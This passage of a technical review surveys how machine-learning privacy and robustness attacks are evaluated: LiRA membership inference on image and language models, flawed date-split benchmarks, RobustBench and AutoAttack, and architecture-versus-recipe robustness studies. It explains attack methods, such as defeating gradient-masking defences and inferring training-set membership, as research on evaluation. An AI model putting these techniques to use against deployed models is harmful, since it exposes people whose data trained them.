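so the score is 20 times as likely if the target trained on the photograph. Now take a plain picture of a truck that any model finds easy, with an out average of 6 and an in average of 6.5. The target is 99.75% confident, a score of 6, and the ratio is about 0.88, which slightly favours non-membership. An attack that looked only at confidence would have ranked the truck above the bird.

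Using in models, which are trained on the example being tested, is inconvenient for a real attacker, who must train new ones for each new example. An "offline" version of the attack needs less computation because it uses only out models, which are trained without the example. It measures how unlikely the target model's score would be if the example were not a member. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the offline version identified 7.1% of members, nearly as many as the 8.4% identified by the full attack.

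### Why the false positive rate has to be so low

Carlini and colleagues report success mainly as the true positive rate, the share of members that the attack identifies, at a false positive rate of 0.1% or even 0.001%. They object that average measures such as accuracy and AUC can hide whether an attack threatens anyone. An attack that identifies one person in a thousand with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an accuracy of 50.05%, the same as a harmless attack that does very slightly better than a coin toss for everybody.

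The simplest attack, which calls an example a member if the model's error on it is low, was about 60% accurate on one CIFAR-10 model. It was good at recognising non-members, but of the 1% of images with the lowest error, which it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 true positives | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
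| Low error | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Modified entropy, with reference models | 59.5% | 0.1% | 77.3% | 1.4% |
| Separate error threshold for each example | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Setting a separate threshold for each example gives lower accuracy than the two attacks above it in the table, but a much higher true positive rate.

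Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are in the training set, and the attacks perform as they did on CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker would correctly identify one member using modified entropy or 84 using LiRA, and would wrongly flag 99 non-members with either method. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA still identifies 2.2% of members, so the attacker would correctly identify 22 members and wrongly flag about one non-member.

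A few exposed examples, such as the bird, can supply most of the confident identifications. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the target's score must be at least 3.09 standard deviations above the out average. A model that trained on the bird exceeds that threshold 46% of the time, compared with 0.5% for one that trained on the truck. An average over the whole dataset largely hides such differences between examples.

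Carlini and colleagues also found pairs of CIFAR-10 models with the same overfitting gap in which one model was 100 times as vulnerable as the other. The gap explained much of SecurityNet's results, but it predicts confident identifications poorly. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's average test loss to its training loss.

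The team also tested LiRA on public CIFAR-10 networks that had been trained on all 50,000 official training images. They trained 256 reference models on random sets of 50,000 images from the full 60,000. LiRA identified about 5% of a public ResNet-34's members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 4% when the reference models were ResNet-18s or ResNet-50s. Because the target was trained on the official training set rather than a random one, the measured error rates still depend on the official training and test images not differing systematically.

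LiRA remains the standard comparison for new attacks, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026).

### Four thousand language models

Language models are a much harder case because training even one reference model can be very expensive. Most researchers therefore used attacks that need no reference models, and these often did no better than guessing. That could mean that the attacks were weak or that language models leak little about which texts they were trained on.

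In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the question by training more than 4,000 networks, including the reference models. The networks were similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and each had between 10 million and about 1 billion weights. The training text came from C4, a large collection of web pages. For each experiment, they fixed a pool of texts, trained every model on a random half of it and usually ran LiRA with 128 reference models. In their main series, they followed common practice by making a single pass through the data and using 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight.

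| Weights (millions) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 44 | 0.620 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 0.678 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

LiRA beat guessing at every size but never reached an AUC of 0.7. More reference models would hardly have helped, since doubling the number of "in" models from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

The table does not isolate the effect of size, because the larger models also trained on more text. The largest trained on 50.9 million examples, against 4.25 million for the 85-million-weight model. When Hayes and colleagues gave every size the same 8.3 million examples, the true positive rate rose steadily with size. The training recipe matters too. In another experiment, the 140-million-weight model had an AUC of 0.573 after one pass, compared with 0.678 in the table, a gap larger than most of the differences between sizes.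 The team attributes it to variation between runs and a substantially different learning rate.

Repeated passes over the training data had a larger effect. Membership inference had an AUC of 0.744 on a 44-million-weight model trained twice on half of its usual data, compared with 0.620 after one pass through all of it. With the 140-million-weight model and about 500,000 examples, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.944 after three, and approached 1.0 after 13.

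The most worrying result for anyone who wants to use membership inference as evidence came from retraining one target. The team trained 127 copies of the 302-million-weight model on the same set of about 500,000 examples, changing only the random seed, and attacked them all with the same reference models. The AUC was stable (0.752, with a standard deviation of 0.007), but decisions about individual texts varied greatly between copies. At a false positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. One likely reason is that the seed sets the order of the training data, and texts used late in training tend to be easier to identify. Testing a single target would have given about the same AUC without revealing that many of the correct verdicts were due to chance.

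### When members are old and non-members are new

Researchers attacking larger public language models had no random split of members and non-members, so they often separated the two by date. WikiMIA, a popular test set of this kind, takes its members from Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and its non-members from event pages from 2023 onwards. The training data of any model trained between those dates could include the older pages but not the newer ones.

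But the older pages also differ from the newer ones in the events they describe and the words they use. A model may predict a 2016 article better than a 2023 one because it was trained on plenty of other text from 2016, even if that article was not in its training data.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested how well membership can be inferred without using the model. Their "blind" attacks look only at the text or, for images, the caption. One extracts every date and guesses "member" if none is too recent. Another is a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and learns from labelled examples which words are common in members. They compared such attacks with the best published attack on each of eight published test sets.

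| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
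| LAION-MI (images with captions) | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg (books) | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, reading the dates alone identified 52.3% of members. For the arXiv test with all earlier papers, the blind attack classified a paper as a member if all the years in its citations were before 2022.

Narrowing the gap to a month reduced the problem but did not remove it. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4", which was released in March, or "iccvfinalcopy", a label from a conference with a March deadline. LAION-MI's members and non-members had been deliberately matched, but stray Russian letters in the captions still helped to tell them apart.

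The test sets are still flawed, even though some of the margins in the table are tiny and Das and colleagues had labelled examples to learn from, which many of the published attacks lacked. If members and non-members can be told apart without the model, a good score is not evidence that the model leaked anything. The published attacks may have detected some real memorisation, but these tests can't measure how much.

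### Repaired benchmarks

Das and colleagues recommended models with a clear split between training and test data, such as those trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. But Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench* that some of the Pythia models, a public family trained on the Pile, learned from a version with duplicates removed, while the test data kept its duplicates. Removing test documents that also appear in the training data doesn't fix this mismatch, because a rare document with two copies in the test data keeps both, while one with two copies in the training data keeps only one. Other researchers had found that a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some splits from which these overlapping documents had been removed.

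Wang and colleagues instead use the order of training. Pythia's developers shuffled the data and saved the model at many points during training. If the tester attacks the version saved at step 97,000, shortly before the end of the first pass, the texts used before that step are members and the texts still to come are non-members. The shuffle assigned texts to these two groups at random, as in a random-half population. As expected, blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505.

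Six published attacks then scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, none significantly better than chance. The standard error was about 0.013, so the tests could have missed a small leak. More importantly, none of the six attacks uses a population of reference models. Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to run that kind of attack, so their result is compatible with the modest success that Hayes and colleagues had.

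Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, instead selected members that matched the non-members in word frequencies and, where possible, date and text quality. They used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data are public. A bag-of-words classifier separated members from non-members with an average AUC of 0.50, which is chance level. Of 18 attacks on models with 1 to 32 billion weights, the best two reached an average AUC of 0.68. One of them, among the oldest and simplest attacks, adjusts the model's error on a text for how well an ordinary compression program can shrink it.

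That average combines very different results for different kinds of text. Among the more effective attacks, the AUC averaged 0.86 on purpose-built mathematics problems and 0.59 on everything else. On academic papers it was 0.50. Exact repetition doesn't explain the pattern, since problems in the most detectable set appeared only 1.25 times on average in the training data. Reworded versions of the same problems might explain it, because a count of exact repeats would probably miss them.

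The matching may also be incomplete. Shi and colleagues discarded non-members that shared too many 13-word sequences with the training data. They could not filter members the same way, because every sequence in a member appears in the training data. Non-members may therefore contain fewer stock passages, which are easy for any language model to predict. A bag-of-words check could miss this difference because it ignores word order. Some of the 0.68 may come from how the texts were selected, as it did in the earlier test sets.

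Shi and colleagues also ran the attacks on members they had chosen without matching, and one attack's AUC changed by 0.42. On a set of mathematical web pages, the AUC of the plain error-based attack rose by 0.29 while that of the compression-based attack fell by 0.31. A flawed split can make a working attack look useless or a useless attack look effective, and there is no simple way to correct older results.

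Where matching isn't possible, a tester can at least measure the problem. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats each test on a model trained on none of the data in question, and counts only the improvement over that model's score as evidence of membership. If the test is 70% accurate on the target model and 62% accurate on the other, the evidence is the difference of eight percentage points.

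### What random halves leave out

A random-half population is very good for measuring how much one architecture, trained with one recipe on one dataset, reveals about its training examples. All 256 CIFAR-10 models behind the main result share these choices, so they can't be used to tell whether another architecture would leak less.

Carlini and colleagues partly filled this gap by training more CIFAR-10 models with different architectures, optimisers and augmentations. Larger networks were more vulnerable within each of the two architecture families they tried, and stronger augmentation made attacks harder. The choice of optimiser had little effect. They also tested attacks that assumed the wrong training recipe for the target, and a wrong guess about augmentation weakened the attack most. But these tests covered one dataset and changed one choice at a time, so they provide little evidence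 about how the choices interact.

Halving the training data also lowers the targets' accuracy. The CIFAR-100 targets classified all their training images correctly but reached only 60% test accuracy, well below that of SecurityNet's public models. LiRA's 27.6% true positive rate on CIFAR-100 may therefore overstate the risk to a network trained on the full dataset.

Training a broader population of small image classifiers mostly takes time. Four architectures and three recipes, with 256 models for each combination, come to 3,072 models, which take about 13 days to train at six minutes each. Language models require far more computation. The largest model that Hayes and colleagues attacked was trained on 20.4 billion tokens, so training 128 reference models of that size would take about 2.6 trillion tokens in total, even for a single architecture and recipe.

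## RobustBench: a collection submitted by its contestants

Researchers submit their own image classifiers to the RobustBench leaderboard. The maintainers attack each one with adversarial examples in the same way, and most of the models are then free to download. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues started the leaderboard because more than 3,000 papers had appeared on the subject, and it was often unclear which defences made a model harder to fool and which only made the usual attacks fail (*RobustBench*, 2021).

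### What the maintainers accept

Each leaderboard limits how much the attacker may change an image. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each colour value may change by up to 8/255 of the full range, or about 0.031. On ImageNet the limit is 4/255. Researchers call these ℓ∞ limits because they restrict only the largest change. A separate CIFAR-10 leaderboard limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to 0.5, which is an ℓ2 limit. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each by only about 0.009. On all these leaderboards, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights.

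Most strong attacks use the model's gradient, which tells the attacker how a small change to each colour value would affect the model's error. The maintainers turn away three kinds of defence that tend to spoil this calculation without making the model much more robust:

- models whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, for example because they round their inputs;
- models that make random choices, so that the same image can get different answers;
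- models that solve an optimisation problem for every image they classify, which makes the gradient very expensive to compute.

Croce and colleagues accept that these rules may bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test for such models. Entrants must also have a public paper describing their method and share the trained weights with the maintainers, who repeat the evaluation.

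### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Strictly speaking, robust accuracy counts only the test images that a model classifies correctly under every change within the limit. For N images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ and a limit ε, it is

R = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. An attack can try only some of the possible changes. If one of them fools the model, the image is not robust. If none does, a better attack might still succeed. The measured value on a set of images can therefore be too high but never too low, and computing the exact value is infeasible for networks of useful size.

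The instructions for Croce and colleagues' software include a demonstration with 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model classifies 46 of them correctly without an attack. A simple attack leaves 29 correct, the first part of the leaderboard's own attack leaves 27, and the second part leaves 26. Someone who stopped after the simple attack would have reported a robust accuracy of 58% instead of 52%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) took a milder shortcut, leaving out one part of the leaderboard's attack and running 40 steps instead of 100, and its scores were about 0.5% higher than the official ones.

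Some models come with a mathematical proof that no allowed change can fool them on certain images, which gives a lower bound on their robust accuracy. One such model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so the true value lies in between. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and almost no other entry has a lower bound.

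### The four parts of AutoAttack

The leaderboard's standard test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a fixed order. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) designed it to run on any model without tuning.

1. **APGD-CE** moves the image in small steps in the direction that most increases the model's error, and trims the total change back to the limit after each step. It adjusts the step size automatically. CE stands for cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's error.
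2. **APGD-DLR** runs the same search with a different measure of error.
3. **FAB** looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image.
4. **Square Attack** ignores the gradient. It tries random changes and keeps those that help.

The second measure of error guards against a simple trick. Let z be the model's raw outputs, before it converts them into probabilities, with z_y the output for the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ the largest and third-largest outputs. APGD-DLR tries to lower

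(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), with the maximum taken over all classes except y

and the model misclassifies the image once this falls below zero. If the outputs are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the value is 0.5. A defender could multiply all outputs by 100. The predictions would stay the same, but the probability of the correct class would round to exactly 1 and the cross-entropy gradient to 0, leaving APGD-CE with no direction to follow. The DLR value would still be 0.5.

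Each attack runs only on images that the earlier attacks failed on. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, whereas DEEPSEC averaged over its attacks. Two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different images, so combining them can be stronger than using either alone.

AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks. A random search should not do better than one that uses the gradient, so when it does, the gradient is probably misleading. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, which had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced that to 7.4%.

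### The leaderboards in 2026

| Leaderboard | Best model | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 | Swin-L, a transformer | 78.62% | 59.68% |

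These were the standings in April and May 2026. (A WideResNet is a ResNet with wider layers, and the two numbers give its depth and how many times wider it is.) The oldest well-known defence on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, from 2018, scores 44.04%, so the best result has risen by almost 30 points. Progress on the leaderboard appears to have stalled since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found in July 2026 that the newest entry dated from 2024.

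### When stronger attacks arrive

Anyone can send the maintainers a stronger attack on a listed model. The leaderboard then shows both the AutoAttack score and the lowest score any attack has achieved, and ranks models by the latter. Such attacks have lowered the scores of several entries that added a component to somebody else's model.

| Added component and dataset | AutoAttack score | Best known score | Best known score of the original model |
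|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (WideResNet-94-16) | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (RaWideResNet-70-16) | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| MeanSparse, ImageNet (Swin-L) | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.56% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

In all five cases, the addition seemed to improve the model under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack then brought its score below the original model's. MeanSparse removes small deviations of the network's internal signals from their average. The signal is therefore constant within that range, which probably deprives the attacker of a useful gradient. The successful attack on the CIFAR models used a smoother approximation of this step to calculate the gradient. For the Neural ODE entry, reusing adversarial examples made against the original model was enough. AutoAttack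 gives a warning for the Neural ODE model but for neither of the MeanSparse models on CIFAR-10, so a score can be unreliable even without a warning.

On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, 16 of the 98 defended models have a best known score below their AutoAttack score. The difference is less than 0.15 points for 11 of them and more than two points for four. Three of those four had been among the five highest AutoAttack scores. Ranking by score favours models whose robustness is overestimated as well as the best models, so errors are more likely at the top than the average suggests. Many of the other 82 models may never have been tested with a tailored attack.

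### What the contestants have in common

The 98 models come from 68 papers, but most have similar architectures. WideResNets make up 74 of them, counting two mixtures that contain one, and 42 of these use either WideResNet-34-10 or WideResNet-28-10. Another 19 are other kinds of ResNet. The remaining five are three transformers, one DenseNet and one plain convolutional network. The 29 defended ImageNet models are more balanced, with 14 transformers, seven ConvNeXts (a modern convolutional design), seven ResNets and one mixture, but they come from only 13 papers.

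The contestants also share training data. All of the top 37 CIFAR-10 models used images from outside the official training set, either real photographs or images made by a generator, and the top ten all used generated images. The best model with no extra images listed scores 58.09%, compared with 73.71% for the leader. Much of that gap may be due to data, but the leading models also tend to be larger, and the leaderboard results don't separate the two effects.

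Nearly all of the models were trained against the same limit that the leaderboard tests, which can leave them weak against other changes to an image. In another of Croce and colleagues' demonstrations, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 74.4% of images with heavy artificial fog, while three robust models correctly classified 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for robust training, which helps on average across a wider set of corruptions such as noise and blur.

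In spring 2026, the leaderboards lacked two strong models that nobody had entered. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a large transformer on synthetic CIFAR-10 images from an earlier WideResNet paper. It reached 74.97% under AutoAttack, which would put it first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. On ImageNet, Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reported 71.0%, more than 11 points above the listed leader. Someone who judged architectures by the CIFAR-10 leaderboard would conclude that WideResNets are the most robust, but they lead partly because most entrants used them.

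The transformer result also shows how a shared recipe can protect a favourite architecture. Entrants usually train WideResNets with an optimiser called SGD. When Wu, Song and colleagues used SGD on a smaller transformer, it reached only 75.06% accuracy on unaltered images, against 94.35% with a newer optimiser called Lion. Switching a WideResNet from SGD to Lion changed its robust accuracy by only 0.11 points. A contestant who tried a transformer with the standard recipe would have had good reason to give up on it. (Some later collections vary architecture and recipe separately.)

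The downloadable set is a further selection, with 75 of the 98 defended models. It leaves out every listed model with a robust accuracy below 41.44%, the score of the weakest model in the set. That suits someone who wants a robust model to use, but a study of why defences fail would lack most of the failures.

### How many independent models is that?

Suppose someone tests a new attack on n models that fall into families of m, and the results for two models in the same family have a correlation of ρ. The average result is then about as precise as one from

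n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 100 models in 10 families of 10 and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 100/5.5, or about 18. If the correlation were 0, all 100 would count in full. If it were 1, each family would count once, for a total of 10.

The difference matters for claims such as "it worked on every model we tried". If an attack succeeds on all of 100 independent models, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 3%. If it succeeds on all of 18, the bound is about 15%.

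For families of unequal size, m becomes the sum of the squared family sizes divided by n. Sorting the 98 CIFAR-10 models into the five architecture families above gives m = 59.7, because most models belong to one family. A correlation of 0.1 would make the 98 models equivalent to about 14 independent ones, and a correlation of 0.5 to about three.

Nobody knows the right correlation, and it depends on what the tester measures. It may be low for robust accuracy, since the WideResNets on the leaderboard range from 0% to 73.71%. It could be close to 1 for an attack that exploits some detail of how ResNets process images. In that case, adding a fourth transformer would help much more than adding another WideResNet-28-10.

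### Objections to the test, and the case for it

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue that AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because it changes images so much that a simple program can detect the attack. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and trained a detector to recognise attacked images by their frequency patterns (how much fine and coarse detail they contain). AutoAttack, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack all fooled the network every time. The detector caught all of the AutoAttack images, but it missed 53% of those from DeepFool and 43% of those from Carlini-Wagner, which both look for the smallest change that will fool the network.

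They also doubt that results on tiny images carry over to larger ones. When ImageNet pictures were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's images, compared with 4% at 64 by 64.

The objection is a good one against using the leaderboard to predict real attacks, but it is weaker against the ranking itself. AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to evade it. The detector had also been trained on examples of the attack it was meant to detect. The published figures imply about 23 false alarms for every 300 attacks it caught, which would be a nuisance in a system that processes mostly clean images.

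Another complaint is that the test is too harsh to compare models without robust training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well behaved, used weaker attacks for its main results because AutoAttack reduced nearly all such models to below 10% accuracy.

The ranking also depends on the single fixed limit, since one model may be ahead at 8/255 and behind at 12/255. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured robustness over a range of limits and found that nearly every defence changed rank. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 limits, 17 defences moved by at least five places. The team also built new combinations of attacks and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 defences not used to choose the combinations. Under ℓ∞ limits, the new combinations came at least as close to the worst known result on up to ten of the 13. AutoAttack is therefore a good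 attack but no longer clearly the best general one.

The maintainers argue for a standard test mainly on practical grounds. Attacks tailored to each defence have exposed many false claims, but they take a lot of time, and their scores are hard to compare because they depend on who designed the attack. An earlier website, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers to attack the listed defences, and too few did. RobustBench combines the two approaches by scoring every model with AutoAttack and using tailored attacks to correct the scores. The corrections to MeanSparse suggest that this works as long as people keep attacking the top-ranked models.

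Croce and colleagues also wanted to improve how attacks are tested. Researchers had often tried new attacks on the same two well-known defences. On one of these, the best three attacks differed by only 0.03 and 0.04 percentage points, too little to show which was best in general. Croce and colleagues warn that a high rank does not guarantee that a model is safe to deploy.

### A general claim drawn from the entries

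Bunzel used the collection to find out how much accuracy models lose on unaltered images when they are made robust. The study compares each of 186 entries on four leaderboards with models trained without any defence.

| Leaderboard | Entries | Average gap to the best ordinary model | Average gap to an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | −12.0 points | −7.6 points |
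| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | −7.7 points | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | −29.5 points | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | −17.9 points | −8.5 points |

Bunzel concludes that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is substantially larger than it usually appears in individual papers. The robust models on these leaderboards are undoubtedly less accurate than ordinary ones, but it is less certain that the size of the gap shows how much accuracy a model must lose to become robust.

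RobustBench entrants compete on robust accuracy, so they have a reason to give up ordinary accuracy whenever that raises their rank. An engineer who puts more weight on ordinary accuracy could choose differently. The MixedNUTS entry on CIFAR-10 combines a robust network with an ordinary one and reaches 95.19% accuracy without attack and 69.71% under attack. A WideResNet-70-16 trained on the same number of synthetic images reaches 93.25% and 70.69%. Compared with it, MixedNUTS gains about two points of ordinary accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy.

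The range of accuracy gaps in RobustBench also depends on which models were submitted. Among the 98 CIFAR-10 entries, the smallest gap to the best ordinary model is 4.27 points. The transformer from Wu, Song and colleagues, which nobody submitted, classifies 95.76% of unaltered images correctly, a gap of only 3.74 points.

The comparison by architecture is also inconclusive. About half of the matches use a related architecture because no figure exists for the exact one, and the ordinary models were trained with different recipes. Training each network twice, with and without the defence, and keeping everything else the same would give a cleaner estimate.

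Selection is less of a problem for claims that need only one example. Croce and colleagues ran membership inference on the downloadable CIFAR-10 models to check a report that robust training makes models leak more about their training data. Some robust models leaked less than an ordinary one, and the gap between training and test accuracy largely determined how much a model leaked. A few such models are enough to refute the idea that robust training always increases leakage, however they were selected. Estimating its average effect on leakage would require a sample that the contestants had not chosen.

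## Collections that separate architecture from training recipe

RobustBench's contestants chose both the architecture and the training recipe of their entries, as did the makers of SecurityNet's public models. In collections gathered this way, newer architectures tend to come with newer recipes. If the newer networks are harder to fool, either the architecture or the recipe could be the reason. Several research groups have therefore trained networks systematically, holding one of the two fixed or varying both.

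### How a recipe can pass for an architecture

A hypothetical collection might contain 100 convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and 100 transformers, which divide the image into patches and compare them. Robust accuracy depends on both the architecture and the training recipe.

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 30% | 40% |
| Transformers | 31% | 41% |

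Transformers are one point better under either recipe. Now suppose that nine in ten convolutional networks use the old recipe and nine in ten transformers use the new one. The averages are

convolutional networks: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 40% = 31%

transformers: 0.1 × 31% + 0.9 × 41% = 40%

The gap has grown to nine points, eight of which come from the training recipe. Adding more models in the same proportions would make the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it.

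Comparing models within each recipe gives the right answer, but only if the collection's labels record the recipe, which SecurityNet's don't. The comparison is also less precise when the groups are unequal in size. If robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points within each group, comparing 90 models with 10 gives a standard error of 3 × √(1/90 + 1/10), or 1 point, which is as large as the real difference. With 50 models in each group, the standard error would be 0.6 points. The unbalanced collection would need about 2.8 times as many models to reach the same precision. If all the transformers used the new recipe and all the convolutional networks the old one, no analysis could separate the effect of architecture from that of the recipe.

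The example assumes that the new recipe helps both architectures equally. Suppose instead that it raised convolutional networks from 30% to 35% and transformers from 25% to 45%. Convolutional networks would be better under the old recipe and transformers under the new one, so a study with a single recipe could not show that the ranking depends on the recipe.

### Every architecture in a small space

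*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) kept the training recipe fixed and varied only the architecture. It used NAS-Bench-201, a set of networks that Dong and Yang published in 2020 for research on neural architecture search, the automated search for good architectures. Each network repeats a small building block called a cell. A cell has six connections, and each carries one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling (which blurs the signal), a skip (which passes it on unchanged) or nothing. That allows 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, but many are equivalent, leaving 6,466 distinct architectures.

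The set includes trained weights for each architecture on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which contains images from 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. Jung and colleagues attacked all 19,398 networks with FGSM, PGD (the standard attack that takes many small gradient steps) and two parts of AutoAttack, APGD-CE and Square Attack. They ran FGSM at 11 perturbation limits and the other attacks at seven.

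Architecture affected robustness a lot, even among networks of the same size. Of the architectures, 408 have exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, so they have the same number of weights. Their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over all attacks and limits, ranged from 21% to 40%. In most of the top 20, the two convolutions come one after the other.

The choice of attack mattered too. A search for architectures that resist FGSM at a limit of 1/255 found networks that scored 69.1%, almost equal to the best in the set (69.2%). The same networks scored only 23.2% under APGD-CE, while another architecture in the set scored 54.0%. A search that relied on FGSM would have missed that architecture. It may be less robust than its score suggests, however, because Jung and colleagues did not run APGD-DLR or FAB, the other two parts of AutoAttack.

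Architectures that resisted FGSM on one dataset tended to resist it on the others. For the multi-step attacks, however, the correlation between rankings on different datasets was close to zero or negative.

### The same architectures with adversarial training

None of those networks had a defence. The most common defence is adversarial training, which attacks the training images during training and teaches the network to classify the altered versions correctly. In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to all 6,466 architectures, on the same three datasets and with three seeds each. They trained about 58,000 networks, which took 107,000 GPU hours, or about 12 years on a single GPU.

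They then compared their CIFAR-10 rankings with those from the undefended networks. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Measure | Rank correlation between undefended and adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 0.977 |
| Accuracy under FGSM, limit 8/255 | 0.931 |
| Accuracy under PGD, limit 8/255 | 0.382 |

An architecture's resistance to PGD without a defence is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance after adversarial training, probably because undefended networks have hardly any resistance to rank at 8/255. The undefended networks that the search program found were already down to about 20% accuracy under APGD-CE at a limit of 1/255. The rankings might agree more closely at smaller limits. The undefended networks were also trained for 200 epochs and the others for 50, so adversarial training may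 not be the only cause of the change in ranking.

Adversarial training made the results more consistent. Architectures ranked similarly on all three datasets, and ordinary accuracy, measured without attack, had a rank correlation of 0.985 with accuracy under PGD. This suggests little need to search for robust architectures separately. The best search by PGD accuracy found networks that scored 48.1% under PGD, only 0.3 points more than those found by the best search by ordinary accuracy. Wu, Liu and colleagues still count this as a success for searching by robust accuracy.

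Some of the consistency comes from architectures that nobody would use. The team grouped the architectures by how many of the six connections carry nothing, and tested the most robust one in each group.

| Empty connections | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 48.3% |
| 1 | 79.3% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 47.1% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 44.4% |
| 4 | 53.2% | 31.9% |

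The best architectures with up to two empty connections are within 1.2 points of each other. Networks with four empty connections do badly at everything, which widens the range of scores and raises the correlations. The two measures agreed less well near the top of the ranking, where an engineer would choose an architecture.

### Are transformers harder to fool?

NAS-Bench-201 has no transformers, yet the best-known dispute about architecture and robustness is over whether transformers resist adversarial examples better than convolutional networks. In 2021, Shao and colleagues reported that transformers did, and that convolutions seemed to make networks easier to fool. Mahmood and colleagues found individual transformers just as vulnerable as convolutional networks.

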